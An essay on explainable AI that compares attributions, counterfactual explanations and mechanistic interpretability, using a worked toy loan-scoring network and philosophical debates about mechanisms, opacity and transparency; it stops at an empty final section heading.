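# What Mechanistic Explanations Add to Explainable AI, and What They Leave Unexplained

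## Opaque decision systems and the ways of explaining them

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to make the workings and outputs of opaque computer systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person that a computer system makes, or largely settles, from data. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) works through cases including loan applications, bail hearings and medical diagnosis. European data protection law defines automated decisions more narrowly, as those that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes dropping this limit when deciding who gets an explanation.

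The system behind such a decision is often a neural network, which is a long chain of simple sums. Each neuron, the network's basic unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a stored number (a weight), adds up the results and passes on the total as its activation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes networks in which a neuron passes on zero instead if its total is negative.

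A training procedure automatically adjusts a network's weights over many examples until the outputs fit the examples well. Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the network's general layout, the learning procedure and the data, but not the final values of the weights, so they only partly determine how the network solves its problem. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say more bluntly in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

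A network can be opaque even to the people who built it. They can read every weight, but there may be billions of them, and the effect of each depends on the values of the others, so nobody can tell by reading them why an applicant got a particular score. Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle. A bank could remove it by publishing its model, but that would not help its own engineers understand the model's scores.

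*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) takes the goal of XAI to be reducing opacity, and counts any information that does so as an explanation. Some researchers try to avoid opacity by building models simple enough to read. Others analyse models after training, and their work has produced several kinds of explanation. An attribution scores how much each input field (one item of the data, such as income) contributed to one output. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the output to change. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal parts that produce a behaviour, what each part does and how they fit together. Mechanistic explanations take much more time and labour than the other two. It is an open question what they let a developer or an auditor know or do that the other two do not.

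### Opacity depends on who is asking

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys leaves the phrase fairly open and says that what counts depends on the kind of process. His example is a mathematical proof, in which one reader may consider a step essential to the justification and another may find it too trivial to include. He also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity, for processes whose relevant elements a person could never fully know, given the kind of being that person is.

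Zednik applies the definition to machine learning. In his account, an element might be a step in turning inputs into outputs, or a momentary state of the system. It is epistemically relevant if someone can cite it to explain another element or the final output. He interprets the impossibility in essential opacity as practical, a result of limited time, money and computing power, so better techniques could reduce the opacity. Kästner and Crook explicitly add the person's aims. For them, the relevant elements are the patterns that sustain a system's behaviour and matter for what that person wants to find out. On this view, a system is transparent only to a particular person for a particular purpose.

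The reference to time in Humphreys's definition matters for systems that change. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that when developers update a model after release, earlier test results describe a model that is no longer running, and the mechanism behind a behaviour may have changed even if performance looks the same. An auditor who understood a bank's network before an update may therefore not understand it afterwards.

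The philosopher Beisbart proposes a rival definition, in which a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Humphreys's basic definition is all or nothing, since one missing element is enough to make a process opaque, whereas difficulty comes in degrees and allows comparisons. The graded definition is probably more useful for judging explanations, because hardly any explanation of a large network removes all of its opacity.

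Tomsett and colleagues sort the people who might ask for an explanation of a machine learning system into six roles, and one person can hold several. In a bank, creators build the system. Operators, typically the staff who deal with customers, enter an applicant's details and read the result. Executors are more senior and decide what the bank does with that result. The decision subject is the applicant. Data subjects are people, such as earlier applicants, whose records went into the training data. Examiners audit the system for safety or legal compliance.

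Zednik uses the same bank to show how much their needs differ. An operator has to know what format to use when entering a date of birth. An executor has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. An auditor wants to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk, and the engineer who must then remove that association needs to know which variables inside the system carry it. Opacity makes all these jobs harder. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) lists, among other scholars' worries, that people cannot properly assess a system's risks before putting it to use and that users may fail to notice bias or spurious reasoning. People's aims can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues observe that an applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may fear that an applicant who knows this will game the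 system.

Zednik concludes that several of these people need to know how the system's outputs relate to facts in the world, such as people's incomes and birthplaces, and do not need to look inside it. That seems right for applicants but is less clear for auditors. Suppose the application form never asks for a birthplace, but the network has inferred it from the home address and other fields. The auditor then has no input field for birthplace to examine. She could still compare similar applicants born at home and abroad, but if she can read and test claims about the network's internals, she can also look for birthplace there. Mechanistic explanations are mostly for technically proficient stakeholders, the developers and auditors with that ability.

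### One loan refusal, explained three ways

A network small enough to check by hand illustrates the differences. Its three inputs are income and debt, both in some unit of money, and the number of late payments on record. Two neurons, or "hidden units", sit between the inputs and the score.

- h1 = max(0, income − debt)
- h2 = max(0, late payments − 1)
- score = 2·h1 − 3·h2

The bank approves a loan if the score is at least 1. The unit h1 measures spare income and never drops below zero. The unit h2 counts late payments after the first, so the first one does not lower the score.

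Ana has an income of 3, a debt of 2 and 2 late payments. That makes h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, so her score is 2 − 3 = −1, and the bank refuses her.

The simplest attribution for Ana gives the rate at which her score changes as each field changes, with the other fields fixed. Her slopes are +2 for income, −2 for debt and −3 for late payments, which makes late payments look like the most influential field. Another method multiplies each slope by the value of the field. It gives +6, −4 and −6 (with a constant of 3, these add up to her score), so income and late payments tie in size. Both calculations are correct. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and this can happen even in a network this small.

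Attributions are still easy to produce and often useful. If a risk score looks too high, an operator can start by checking the fields that contributed most. In Zednik's example, she would check for a wrongly formatted date of birth before a misspelt surname. LIME, a popular method, gets its scores by fitting a simple linear model that approximates the real one. Kästner and Crook credit it with helping people judge which of two competing systems is better.

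In a counterfactual explanation, the system returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different one if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. For Ana, one fewer late payment would bring h2 down to zero and her score up to 2, an approval. One more unit of income would also get her the loan, since 2·2 − 3 = 1, and so would one less unit of debt.

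Wachter and colleagues treat the smallest change as ideal but allow that another may be more helpful, depending partly on whether the person can make it. Ana cannot undo a late payment, but she might be able to earn more. Their explanations are meant for the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it or get a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the system's internal logic.

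A mechanistic explanation traces a decision through the hidden units. Ana's spare income adds 2 to her score through h1, but her second late payment activates h2, which subtracts 3. An intervention can test this account. It means changing one value, in the input or inside the network, while holding others fixed, and seeing what else changes. Setting h2 to zero while leaving Ana's application unchanged gives a score of 2.

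Removing one of Ana's late payments also gave a score of 2, the same result as forcing h2 to zero. The two changes give different results for someone with her income and debt but 5 late payments, whose score is 2 − 12 = −10. Removing one late payment raises that score only to −7, which is still a refusal, whereas forcing h2 to zero still gives 2. Intervening on the hidden unit isolates the whole effect of late payments on the score, however many there are.

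Ben has an income of 1, a debt of 4 and 1 late payment. Both hidden units are at zero, his score is 0, and the bank refuses him too. One more unit of income would add nothing to his score, because his income would still fall short of his debt and h1 would stay at zero. Someone going by Ana's slopes would wrongly expect it to add 2 and win him the loan. Anyone who knows what h1 does can predict the true result without trying it. They can also predict that extra income will start to count once his income exceeds his debt, and that he needs an income half a unit above his debt to be approved.

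| Case | Income | Debt | Late payments | h1 | h2 | Score | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| Ana, one late payment fewer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| Ana, one more unit of income | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| Ana, h2 forced to zero | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| Ben, one more unit of income | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
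| Ben, four more units of income | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | approve |

Using Ana's slopes for Ben is a misuse, since an attribution applies to only one output. Ben's own slopes are zero for both income and debt. That is accurate, but he might conclude that his income doesn't matter, when an income of 5 would get him the loan. A counterfactual explanation for Ben would correct that impression. But neither method gives a single account that covers Ana, Ben and every later applicant. Kästner and Crook make this complaint more generally, arguing that people cannot learn from LIME or counterfactual explanations how a system's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, or use them to predict how it will behave in new circumstances. With three input fields, one could manage without such an account by running every plausible applicant through the network. Real systems have far too many possible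 inputs for that, so Kästner and Crook think testing alone will often not be enough.

### Finding the parts in a real network

The toy example makes mechanistic explanation look easier than it is. Its hidden units had labels, "spare income" and "late payments after the first", because its formulas were written with those meanings. Philosophers of science use "mechanism" to mean a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. Training does not label the parts of a network, so researchers have to discover what they are. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, which Sharkey and colleagues divide into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses.

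Individual neurons are often poor units for explaining a network, although they are the obvious place to start. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite the neuron contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they concluded that it was not responding to some subtle shared property. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons quickly make a network hard to reason about, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single connection between them stands for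 twenty-five possible relations.

Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to explain why training would produce neurons with more than one meaning. In their example, a network has one neuron, which can only be on or off, and must predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with a different correct word. If the neuron switches on in only one situation, the network gets that one right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average penalty in training is then ¾·ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron switches on in two of the situations, the network always has to guess between two words, and the average penalty is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because its penalty is lower.

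A change to the loan network shows how this affects an explanation. The network gains a second layer with two neurons, a = h1 + h2 and b = h1 + 2·h2, and computes the score as 7a − 5b. Every applicant gets the same score as before. A researcher who can see only a and b finds that both rise with spare income and with late payments. For Ana, a is 2 and b is 3. Forcing b to zero changes her score to 14, and forcing a to zero changes it to −15. Neither score is much use, because each neuron mixes spare income with late payments. The information about late payments is still there, as the difference b − a. To remove it, the researcher has to change both neurons together, from 2 and 3 to 1 and 1, which makes the score 2 again.

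The researcher has found an internal feature, a pattern of activity inside a network that stands for some property and often involves many neurons. Olah and colleagues think of internal features as directions, or weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Barez and colleagues are less specific about the geometry, but they ask for evidence that the pattern predicts the presence of the property and that changing the pattern changes the behaviour that goes with the property.

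With two internal features in two neurons, school algebra is enough to separate them. Many researchers suspect that real networks represent far more internal features than they have neurons, though Barez and colleagues insist that this is still a hypothesis. A widely used tool for that situation is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a combination of a few internal features out of many. The version that Bricken and colleagues built takes a list of activations x, computes a strength f for each candidate feature, and then rebuilds the activations as

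x ≈ c + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …

where c is a constant and each d is a fixed direction. (In the loan network's second layer, the directions would be (1, 1) for spare income and (1, 2) for late payments.) Training penalises the gap between x and the rebuilt version, and it also penalises the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Without that second penalty the problem would have no definite answer, because in their main example the autoencoder had to find 4,096 strengths from the activations of only 512 neurons. The features come out numbered, without names. To name one, researchers look at which inputs activate it and at what happens further along in the network when they change it.

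Rewriting activations as autoencoder features loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the data used to train it, which is awkward because its users hoped it would find a network's basic units. Neurons may be easier to interpret than the cat-and-car example suggests. Barez and colleagues mention recent findings that the wide inner layers of language models hold more interpretable representations, which don't need a second network to extract them.

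Once researchers have identified some internal features, they can study how the network computes one from another. A circuit is a connected subset of a network that turns some internal features into others or into an output. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced how a car detector uses wheel and window detectors. The loan network is small enough to be a single circuit, in which spare income contributes to the score with a weight of +2 and late payments with a weight of −3.

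Interventions connect a circuit to what the system does, but Barez and colleagues stress that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it. Forcing h2 to zero gets Ana her loan, and so does forcing h1 up from 1 to 2. These two results alone do not settle whether the bank refused her for paying late or for having too little to spare.

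## The philosophical case for explaining a network by its parts

Biologists can often change what an organism does without knowing how it does it, just as a researcher can get Ana her loan by forcing either hidden unit. From about 2000, philosophers known as the new mechanists developed a theory of what else biologists have to find out before they have an explanation. An older theory held that scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws. The new mechanists thought this a poor account of the life sciences, where researchers mostly explain things by describing how they work.

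The best-known definition of a mechanism (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) requires its organised parts and activities to bring about a change regularly, from a starting condition to a finishing one. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) summed up the approach as "explaining why by explaining how". *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) uses the example of a nerve cell that releases chemical messengers at one end when they reach the other. Knowing this regularity is enough to predict what the cell will do, but it leaves the cell a black box, so new mechanists do not count it as an explanation. They would explain that the messengers bind to channels in the membrane, the channels open, sodium rushes in, and more channels open along the cell until calcium enters at the far end and the cell releases its own messengers. Each channel is also a mechanism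 with smaller parts, and explanations stop at whatever parts a field regards as unproblematic.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes three steps that scientists use to find mechanisms. Decomposition means breaking a behaviour into simpler tasks. Localisation means finding the part of the system that performs each task. Recomposition, which is optional, means putting the parts back together, for example in a computer model, to see whether they produce the behaviour.

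In the loan network, scoring an applicant breaks down into measuring spare income, counting late payments after the first, and weighing one against the other. A researcher can localise the first two tasks in h1 and h2. If she can see only the second layer, she has to localise the late-payment count in the difference b − a. To recompose the network, she could build a new one with two hidden units and weights of 2 and −3, and check that it gives every applicant the same score.

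Kästner and Crook rely heavily on recomposition. In their main example, researchers rebuilt by hand the circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, and the copy responded to images much as the original did. They call this a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. But the loan network produces the same scores with or without its second layer, so a copy can match a network's outputs and still differ from it inside.

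### From separate facts to safety

Kästner and Crook think that once a trained network is complex enough, researchers should study it as biologists study organisms. Set out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. Separate explainability methods, each used in its own context, produce facts that do not add up to an account of how the system works.
2. To use a system safely where a lot is at stake, people have to anticipate what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried.
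3. Only knowledge of the system's functional organisation (what its parts do and how they work together) lets them do that.
4. So researchers need mechanistic explanations of such systems.

Kästner and Crook compare an explainability method to an EEG, which measures electrical potentials in the brain but cannot reveal the brain's structure. Each method captures one kind of information, and the pieces often stay unconnected. Kästner and Crook call an explanation holistic if it covers a model's entire functional structure. Some methods cover a whole model without meeting this standard. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how a model's output varies on average with one input field, but it doesn't show how the model is organised internally.

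This is a reasonable complaint about how people normally use these methods, but it is less convincing against outside testing in general, because a patient tester can connect her own results. She could take Ben's application, with its debt of 4, and raise the income one unit at a time. The score would stay at 0 until the income reached 4, and then rise by 2 per unit. After trying other debts, she would know, without looking inside the network, that it responds to the gap between income and debt.

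Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the usual contrast between mechanistic and behavioural research is misleading. Mechanistic researchers already judge a part's role by how the model behaves when they change it, and careful studies of edge cases and breakdowns can help them guess at a mechanism. Kästner and Crook themselves say that mechanistic research differs from the rest of XAI in how researchers coordinate their methods, not in which methods they use. If so, their objection to LIME and counterfactual explanations is partly that people use these methods one at a time.

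Real systems have too many possible inputs to test them all. Testers can still estimate how often a system fails on inputs like the ones they tried, but they learn much less about kinds of input that never occurred to them. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. People could fool it by sticking a label with the word "phone" on an apple. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this, and that a method that highlighted the label as important would not have explained why the model relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. Testers could have found the problem without looking inside, but they would have needed a reason to try a labelled apple, such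 as knowing about those neurons.

Kästner and Crook also appeal to the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system should properly understand its capacities and limitations and be able to intervene in its operation. Kästner and Crook think this requires detailed knowledge of the system's functional organisation. The wording does not obviously require that much, since a person can know what a system is bad at without knowing why.

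The weakest part of the argument is the word "only". The tester who raised Ben's income could predict that an income of 5 would get him the loan, so knowing the parts is not the only way to predict untried cases. It is more plausible that people who know the parts predict new behaviour better than people who spent the same time and money on testing. Philosophers can make this claim precise and give reasons to expect it, but establishing it requires comparing the two groups.

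Kästner and Crook sometimes qualify their claim that only mechanistic research will do. They recommend using it alongside testing and the simpler methods, and they allow that it might be worth the resources only where the stakes are high. Some critics doubt that it can predict what a model will do in messy social settings. Kästner and Crook reply that it won't predict everything but should give more general insights than the alternatives.

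This argument also calls for far more knowledge than researchers have. A holistic explanation covers the whole model, but the curve circuit takes up only part of the first five layers of a 22-layer network. Kästner and Crook address the worry that big models are hopelessly complex. They answer that researchers look for patterns, which may involve many parameters and often recur, and that researchers may be able to automate some of the search. They add that an explanation can bring important benefits without covering every parameter. That is sensible, but it weakens the argument's connection with safety, because a partial explanation of CLIP that left out the neurons for images and text would not have warned anyone about the apple.

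Another worry is that developers will build new models faster than anyone can explain the old ones. Kästner and Crook hope that findings will carry over between models, because systems that perform the same complex task efficiently may arrive at similar solutions. They also think the slowness could help, because if regulators required some mechanistic explanation before a risky system went into use, politicians and the public would have time to react. But regulators could impose a delay in other ways, and a useful delay would not show that the explanations are good.

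### Whether a network is a mechanism at all

Rabiza concludes, more modestly, that mechanistic research can uncover relevant elements that simpler techniques may overlook. This is much easier to defend, since a few good cases would be enough. He draws on language models as well as image classifiers, using the autoencoder work of Bricken and colleagues. He also puts more emphasis on the fact that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. Researchers could explain one model at several levels, showing individual parameters to a developer looking for an error and a simplified overview to a customer. He accepts that this needs testing on the people concerned, and that the more detailed explanations probably require more technical skill.

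He then takes up a more basic objection, that neural networks may not be mechanisms. Craver argued in 2007 that a full mechanistic explanation must specify every causally relevant part and operation, with no gaps or placeholders. A neural network seems to fail this standard because it is a mathematical specification, and the computer that runs it usually just multiplies large tables of numbers. The bank's server contains no physical object that is h2, in the way that a nerve cell's membrane contains physical channels. Chips with a physical node for each neuron do exist, but they are rare.

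Rabiza borrows one reply from a 2011 paper that Craver himself wrote with Piccinini. Craver and Piccinini treat a functional description as a "mechanism sketch", which describes what the parts do but omits some structural details. Rabiza thinks a sketch is usually enough for XAI. Someone checking a loan model for bias doesn't need to know about voltages, although hardware can matter in special cases, such as running a large language model on a phone.

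His other reply uses Piccinini's 2015 account of functional mechanisms, which applies even to computing systems that nobody has built. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has a tape and a device that moves along it, reading and writing symbols. The functions and organisation of these parts explain what the machine computes, even if it exists only on paper.

These replies seem good enough to justify talking about mechanisms in networks. A researcher can force h2 to zero and predict the new score whatever hardware the bank uses, which is the sort of causal knowledge the new mechanists wanted. But although a researcher can ignore the hardware and call the explanation a sketch, that doesn't justify explaining only a tenth of the network. For anyone worried about safety, the unexplained nine tenths matter far more than the hardware.

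A network might also be a mechanism that we can't usefully break into parts. In some systems, each component's behavior depends so heavily on many others that it has no stable function to describe. Rabiza thinks complex networks may be like this and warns against generalizing from small ones. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with one layer, whereas GPT-3, an early large language model, has 96. Where decomposition fails, Rabiza suggests trying explanations from network science, which use the overall pattern of connections.

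Kästner and Crook reply that decomposition can be worthwhile even if functions don't line up with neurons or layers. They regard decomposability as a matter of degree, and say that researchers can find out how decomposable a particular network is only by seriously trying to decompose it. This seems right, and it means that neither they nor their critics can settle the question in advance.

The comparison with biology raises another doubt, because after decades of work neuroscientists still lack a comprehensive mechanistic account of the brain. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful about networks. Developers know a network's layout, training data and weights exactly, can perform any experiment they like on it, and could design future networks to be easier to study. An outside auditor may have much less to work with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in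 Mechanistic Interpretability*, make similar points about access, but they also stress how strange the situation is, comparing researchers to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will and still doesn't understand the whole. Even with perfect access, researchers face the problem of complexity, as neuroscientists do.

### Choosing the parts

Even if a network can be divided into parts, it can be divided in many ways. Franklin-Hall raises this problem against the new mechanists in biology. Suppose someone divides the nerve cell into four big chunks. Chemical messengers change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases messengers. This account is true and describes organised parts and real causes, but it is useless as an explanation. A description of every atom in the cell would also be true, but far too detailed. The new mechanists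 agree that explanations should use good parts at the right level. Franklin-Hall objects that they have not said what makes a part good or a level right.

Craver's most developed proposal is a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part can change what the whole does, and setting the whole to work can change what the part does. Franklin-Hall shows that quarter-cells pass this test. The same problem arises in the second layer of the loan network. Forcing neuron b to zero changes Ana's score from −1 to 14, and taking a late payment off her application changes b from 3 to 1. So b passes, although it combines spare income and late payments. The difference b − a, which tracks late payments alone, also passes, so the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

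Appealing to levels does not help new mechanists decide which parts to use, because they usually define the next level down as that of a mechanism's immediate components, so they must identify the components before they can find the level. They could instead say that good parts are the ones competent researchers use. Franklin-Hall considers this a retreat, because it reports what scientists do without explaining why it works. It would be especially unhelpful for neural networks, where researchers still disagree about whether to use neurons, autoencoder features or something else.

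Williams and colleagues think it is a mistake to expect a single correct set of parts for a network. Researchers who train autoencoders get a few broad internal features or many narrow ones depending on the settings, and they often take this variation as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without deciding which are the real parts of nature. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose.

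By that standard, b − a is better than b for an engineer who wants to remove the effect of late payments, because it picks out exactly what she has to change. Quarter-cells do badly because a drug designer can do much less with a quarter of a cell than with a channel. Franklin-Hall wanted a principle that would identify the good parts. This answer is only practical, but researchers can at least test it. It is also awkward for auditing, because two auditors with different purposes could divide the same bank's network differently and both be right. A regulator who asks for "the" mechanism behind a refusal would have to say what the explanation is for.

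### Four marks of a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to say which explanations of neural networks count as mechanistic in the first place. They require four things.

| Mark | What it requires | An explanation that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the network itself and not the software around it | An account of a chatbot's answer based on the reasoning it wrote out beforehand |
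| Ontic | It refers to things that exist, as far as anyone knows | A pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed it |
| Causal-mechanistic | It goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps | A metal rod expanded because all metals expand when heated |
| Falsifiable | Some possible finding would show it to be wrong | A description of a neuron's role so vague that any result would fit it |

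They claim that explanations with all four marks are different from others, not more valuable. Attributions and counterfactual explanations fall outside the definition because neither traces the steps inside the network.

The model-level requirement leaves out facts that matter to the person a decision affects. The bank refuses Ana because her score is below 1, and that threshold is not in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations of a model may give people little information about a larger system, such as one in which several models work together. They describe the field's focus on models as a historical accident.

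The ban on gaps is very strict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure how close an explanation comes to meeting it by its faithfulness, which concerns the computation as well as the output. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. The formula 7a − 5b gets every score of the original loan network right, but it is an unfaithful explanation because that network has no second layer and so no a or b. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also mention real explanations that fall short more obviously, because a model's performance changes noticeably when researchers substitute them for the computation they are supposed to describe.

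The ontic requirement, that an explanation's internal features be real, is harder to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an old argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. They argue that if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, and its features also behave as expected under intervention, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong. This is reasonable, but their further conclusion, that a network has a unique ideal explanation, does not follow. One researcher can describe the loan network's second layer by the values of a and b, and another by spare income and late payments, and both descriptions will predict exactly the same activations.

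They themselves hold that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it and what concepts those people already have, which fits better with the view of Williams and colleagues. A list of every calculation that led to an output is a complete explanation, and even proves that the input gives that output, but hardly anyone would learn anything from it. A useful explanation has to be much shorter and in terms that people can understand.

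An explanation of a network that humans can understand may not exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that one does "explanatory optimism". Given enough time, good explanations and memory aids, humans could understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour in the strong version of the conjecture, and most of it in the weak version. Both versions apply only to systems within some class of complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. The danger is that networks rely on "alien concepts", which nobody could ever translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weak version a precondition for the whole field, but they do not argue that it is true.

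Kästner and Crook are more confident. They say that people who lack the concepts to describe a network can invent them, as life scientists have often done. The researchers who studied InceptionV1 borrowed the idea of recurring "motifs" from biologists who study biological networks. These examples show that researchers can acquire concepts they lacked at first. But they are weak evidence that no concept is beyond scientists' reach, because a history of the concepts scientists have formed would leave out any they could not form.

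An auditor might need more than the weak version, because she could understand most of what a lending model does and still not know why it rejects one small group of applicants who should get loans.

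## Which kinds of transparency and understanding a mechanism provides

Someone can understand a program well in one respect and hardly at all in another, so philosophers have distinguished several kinds of "transparency" and "understanding". Speith et al. think that progress in XAI is held back by a lack of clarity about what it means to understand an AI system. A mechanistic explanation helps a lot with some kinds of understanding and very little with others.

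### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) describes three things a skilled person might know about a program. Algorithmic transparency, which she mostly calls functional transparency, is knowledge of the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a single run, with particular data on a particular machine.

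Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same model with two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. They had known the algorithm without fully knowing how the code carried it out. Someone who knows both can still be misled by a particular run. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody would find that fault by reading the program.

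Someone could know the loan network's structure but miss its algorithm. In the version with a second layer, an engineer might have a complete diagram showing that the score is 7a − 5b and how neurons a and b depend on the hidden units. Until she does the algebra, she may not realise that each late payment after the first lowers an applicant's score by 3 points.

Creel doubts that a map of the parts would help much with a deep network, whose neurons are "tiny, simple, and numerous". A patient person with the weights and an image could trace every neuron's response and predict how the network will classify it. They would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed.

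Rabiza replies that researchers can use better units than neurons, such as circuits and patterns of activation. He thinks a map of these can substantially reduce structural opacity, even if it leaves some of what the neurons do obscure. But using better units can make the map longer. The autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained had eight times as many features as there were neurons. A human judge who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret, which deals with Creel's complaint that the parts are too simple to mean much.

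Rabiza also concedes that breaking a model into its functions does not fully provide algorithmic transparency. This seems to understate what the breakdown provides when researchers have completely recovered a circuit. The researchers who rebuilt InceptionV1's curve circuit by hand followed an algorithm they had inferred. Simple edge filters feed into detectors for rough lines, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into ten neurons that detect curves. That is an algorithm for detecting curves, at least to a good approximation. They lacked the algorithm for the rest of the classifier, including how it uses curves to recognise a dog, and to that extent transparency is incomplete because only part of the model has been explained.

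Coverage also has to include the connections between features. A researcher who could name every autoencoder feature but didn't know how the network combines them would not know its algorithm. Creel describes a similar problem in climate models, which programmers assemble from smaller models of things such as clouds, oceans and ice. Programmers often make these pieces work together with "kludges", local fixes that have no theoretical justification and can change what the whole model computes. Training might well produce something similar in a neural network.

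Rabiza would also be right, even with perfect coverage, if a complete circuit were too long for anyone to grasp as a set of rules. Researchers would then have the whole structure but still lack the algorithm in Creel's sense.

Researchers can also learn about an algorithm without finding the parts that carry it out. Zednik describes a 2018 study of networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. If a network works out each bracket before using the result, it should hold −1 after reading the 3. If it instead removes the brackets as it goes, switching plus and minus where necessary, it should hold 6 at that point. Hupkes and colleagues trained additional networks, called diagnostic classifiers, to estimate the running total from the original network's activations. The estimates fitted the bracket-removing strategy better. An engineer can learn something about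 the method this way, but Zednik points out that it is unclear how she could use a diagnostic classifier to change the network's behaviour.

Creel credits LIME with a partial form of algorithmic transparency because it gives a doctor the main factors behind one diagnosis, such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue. She accepts that the diagnostic system never builds such a list itself. If this is enough for partial transparency, a recovered circuit provides at least as much, since it gives a rule that the network actually follows over many inputs.

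Mechanistic explanations contribute least to run transparency. As Rabiza says, they describe an abstract mathematical model, so they usually miss problems that come from the hardware or from unexpected data. If a bank clerk typed Ana's debt incorrectly, for example, the bank would have to check its records to find the error, even if it had a correct explanation of the network.

Creel also counts facts about the data as part of run transparency. She describes how Google researchers used visualisation to generate images of what a classifier had learned to recognise as a dumbbell. The images included arms, and the researchers suspected that the network had never been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without someone holding it. Mechanistic researchers use visualisation too, so their work can reveal problems in the training data, even though a description of the circuit doesn't include that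 data.

### Reading the network and reading its output

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, distinguish opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems. Opaque systems offer no insight into their algorithmic mechanisms. Users can analyse interpretable systems mathematically, and Rabiza's examples of these include regression models and decision trees. A comprehensible system, as Rabiza explains the term, comes with symbols such as words or pictures that help users make sense of an output, even if the system's inner workings are opaque.

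The loan network is interpretable to an engineer, but Ana sees only a score of −1. The bank could make the system more comprehensible by printing "too many late payments" next to the score. But it could print the same words for an enormous network that nobody had analysed, and Ana couldn't tell whether they matched the computation. A technically proficient auditor could use a mechanistic explanation to check whether they did.

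Rabiza concludes that mechanistic explanations can make a system more interpretable without making it more comprehensible. Researchers have tried to make systems easier to comprehend by having a language model write a short description of each internal feature. They test a description by having another model use it to predict when the feature will be active. Descriptions of autoencoder features did better on this test than descriptions of neurons, but people still need background knowledge to understand the descriptions.

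### Answering "what if" questions

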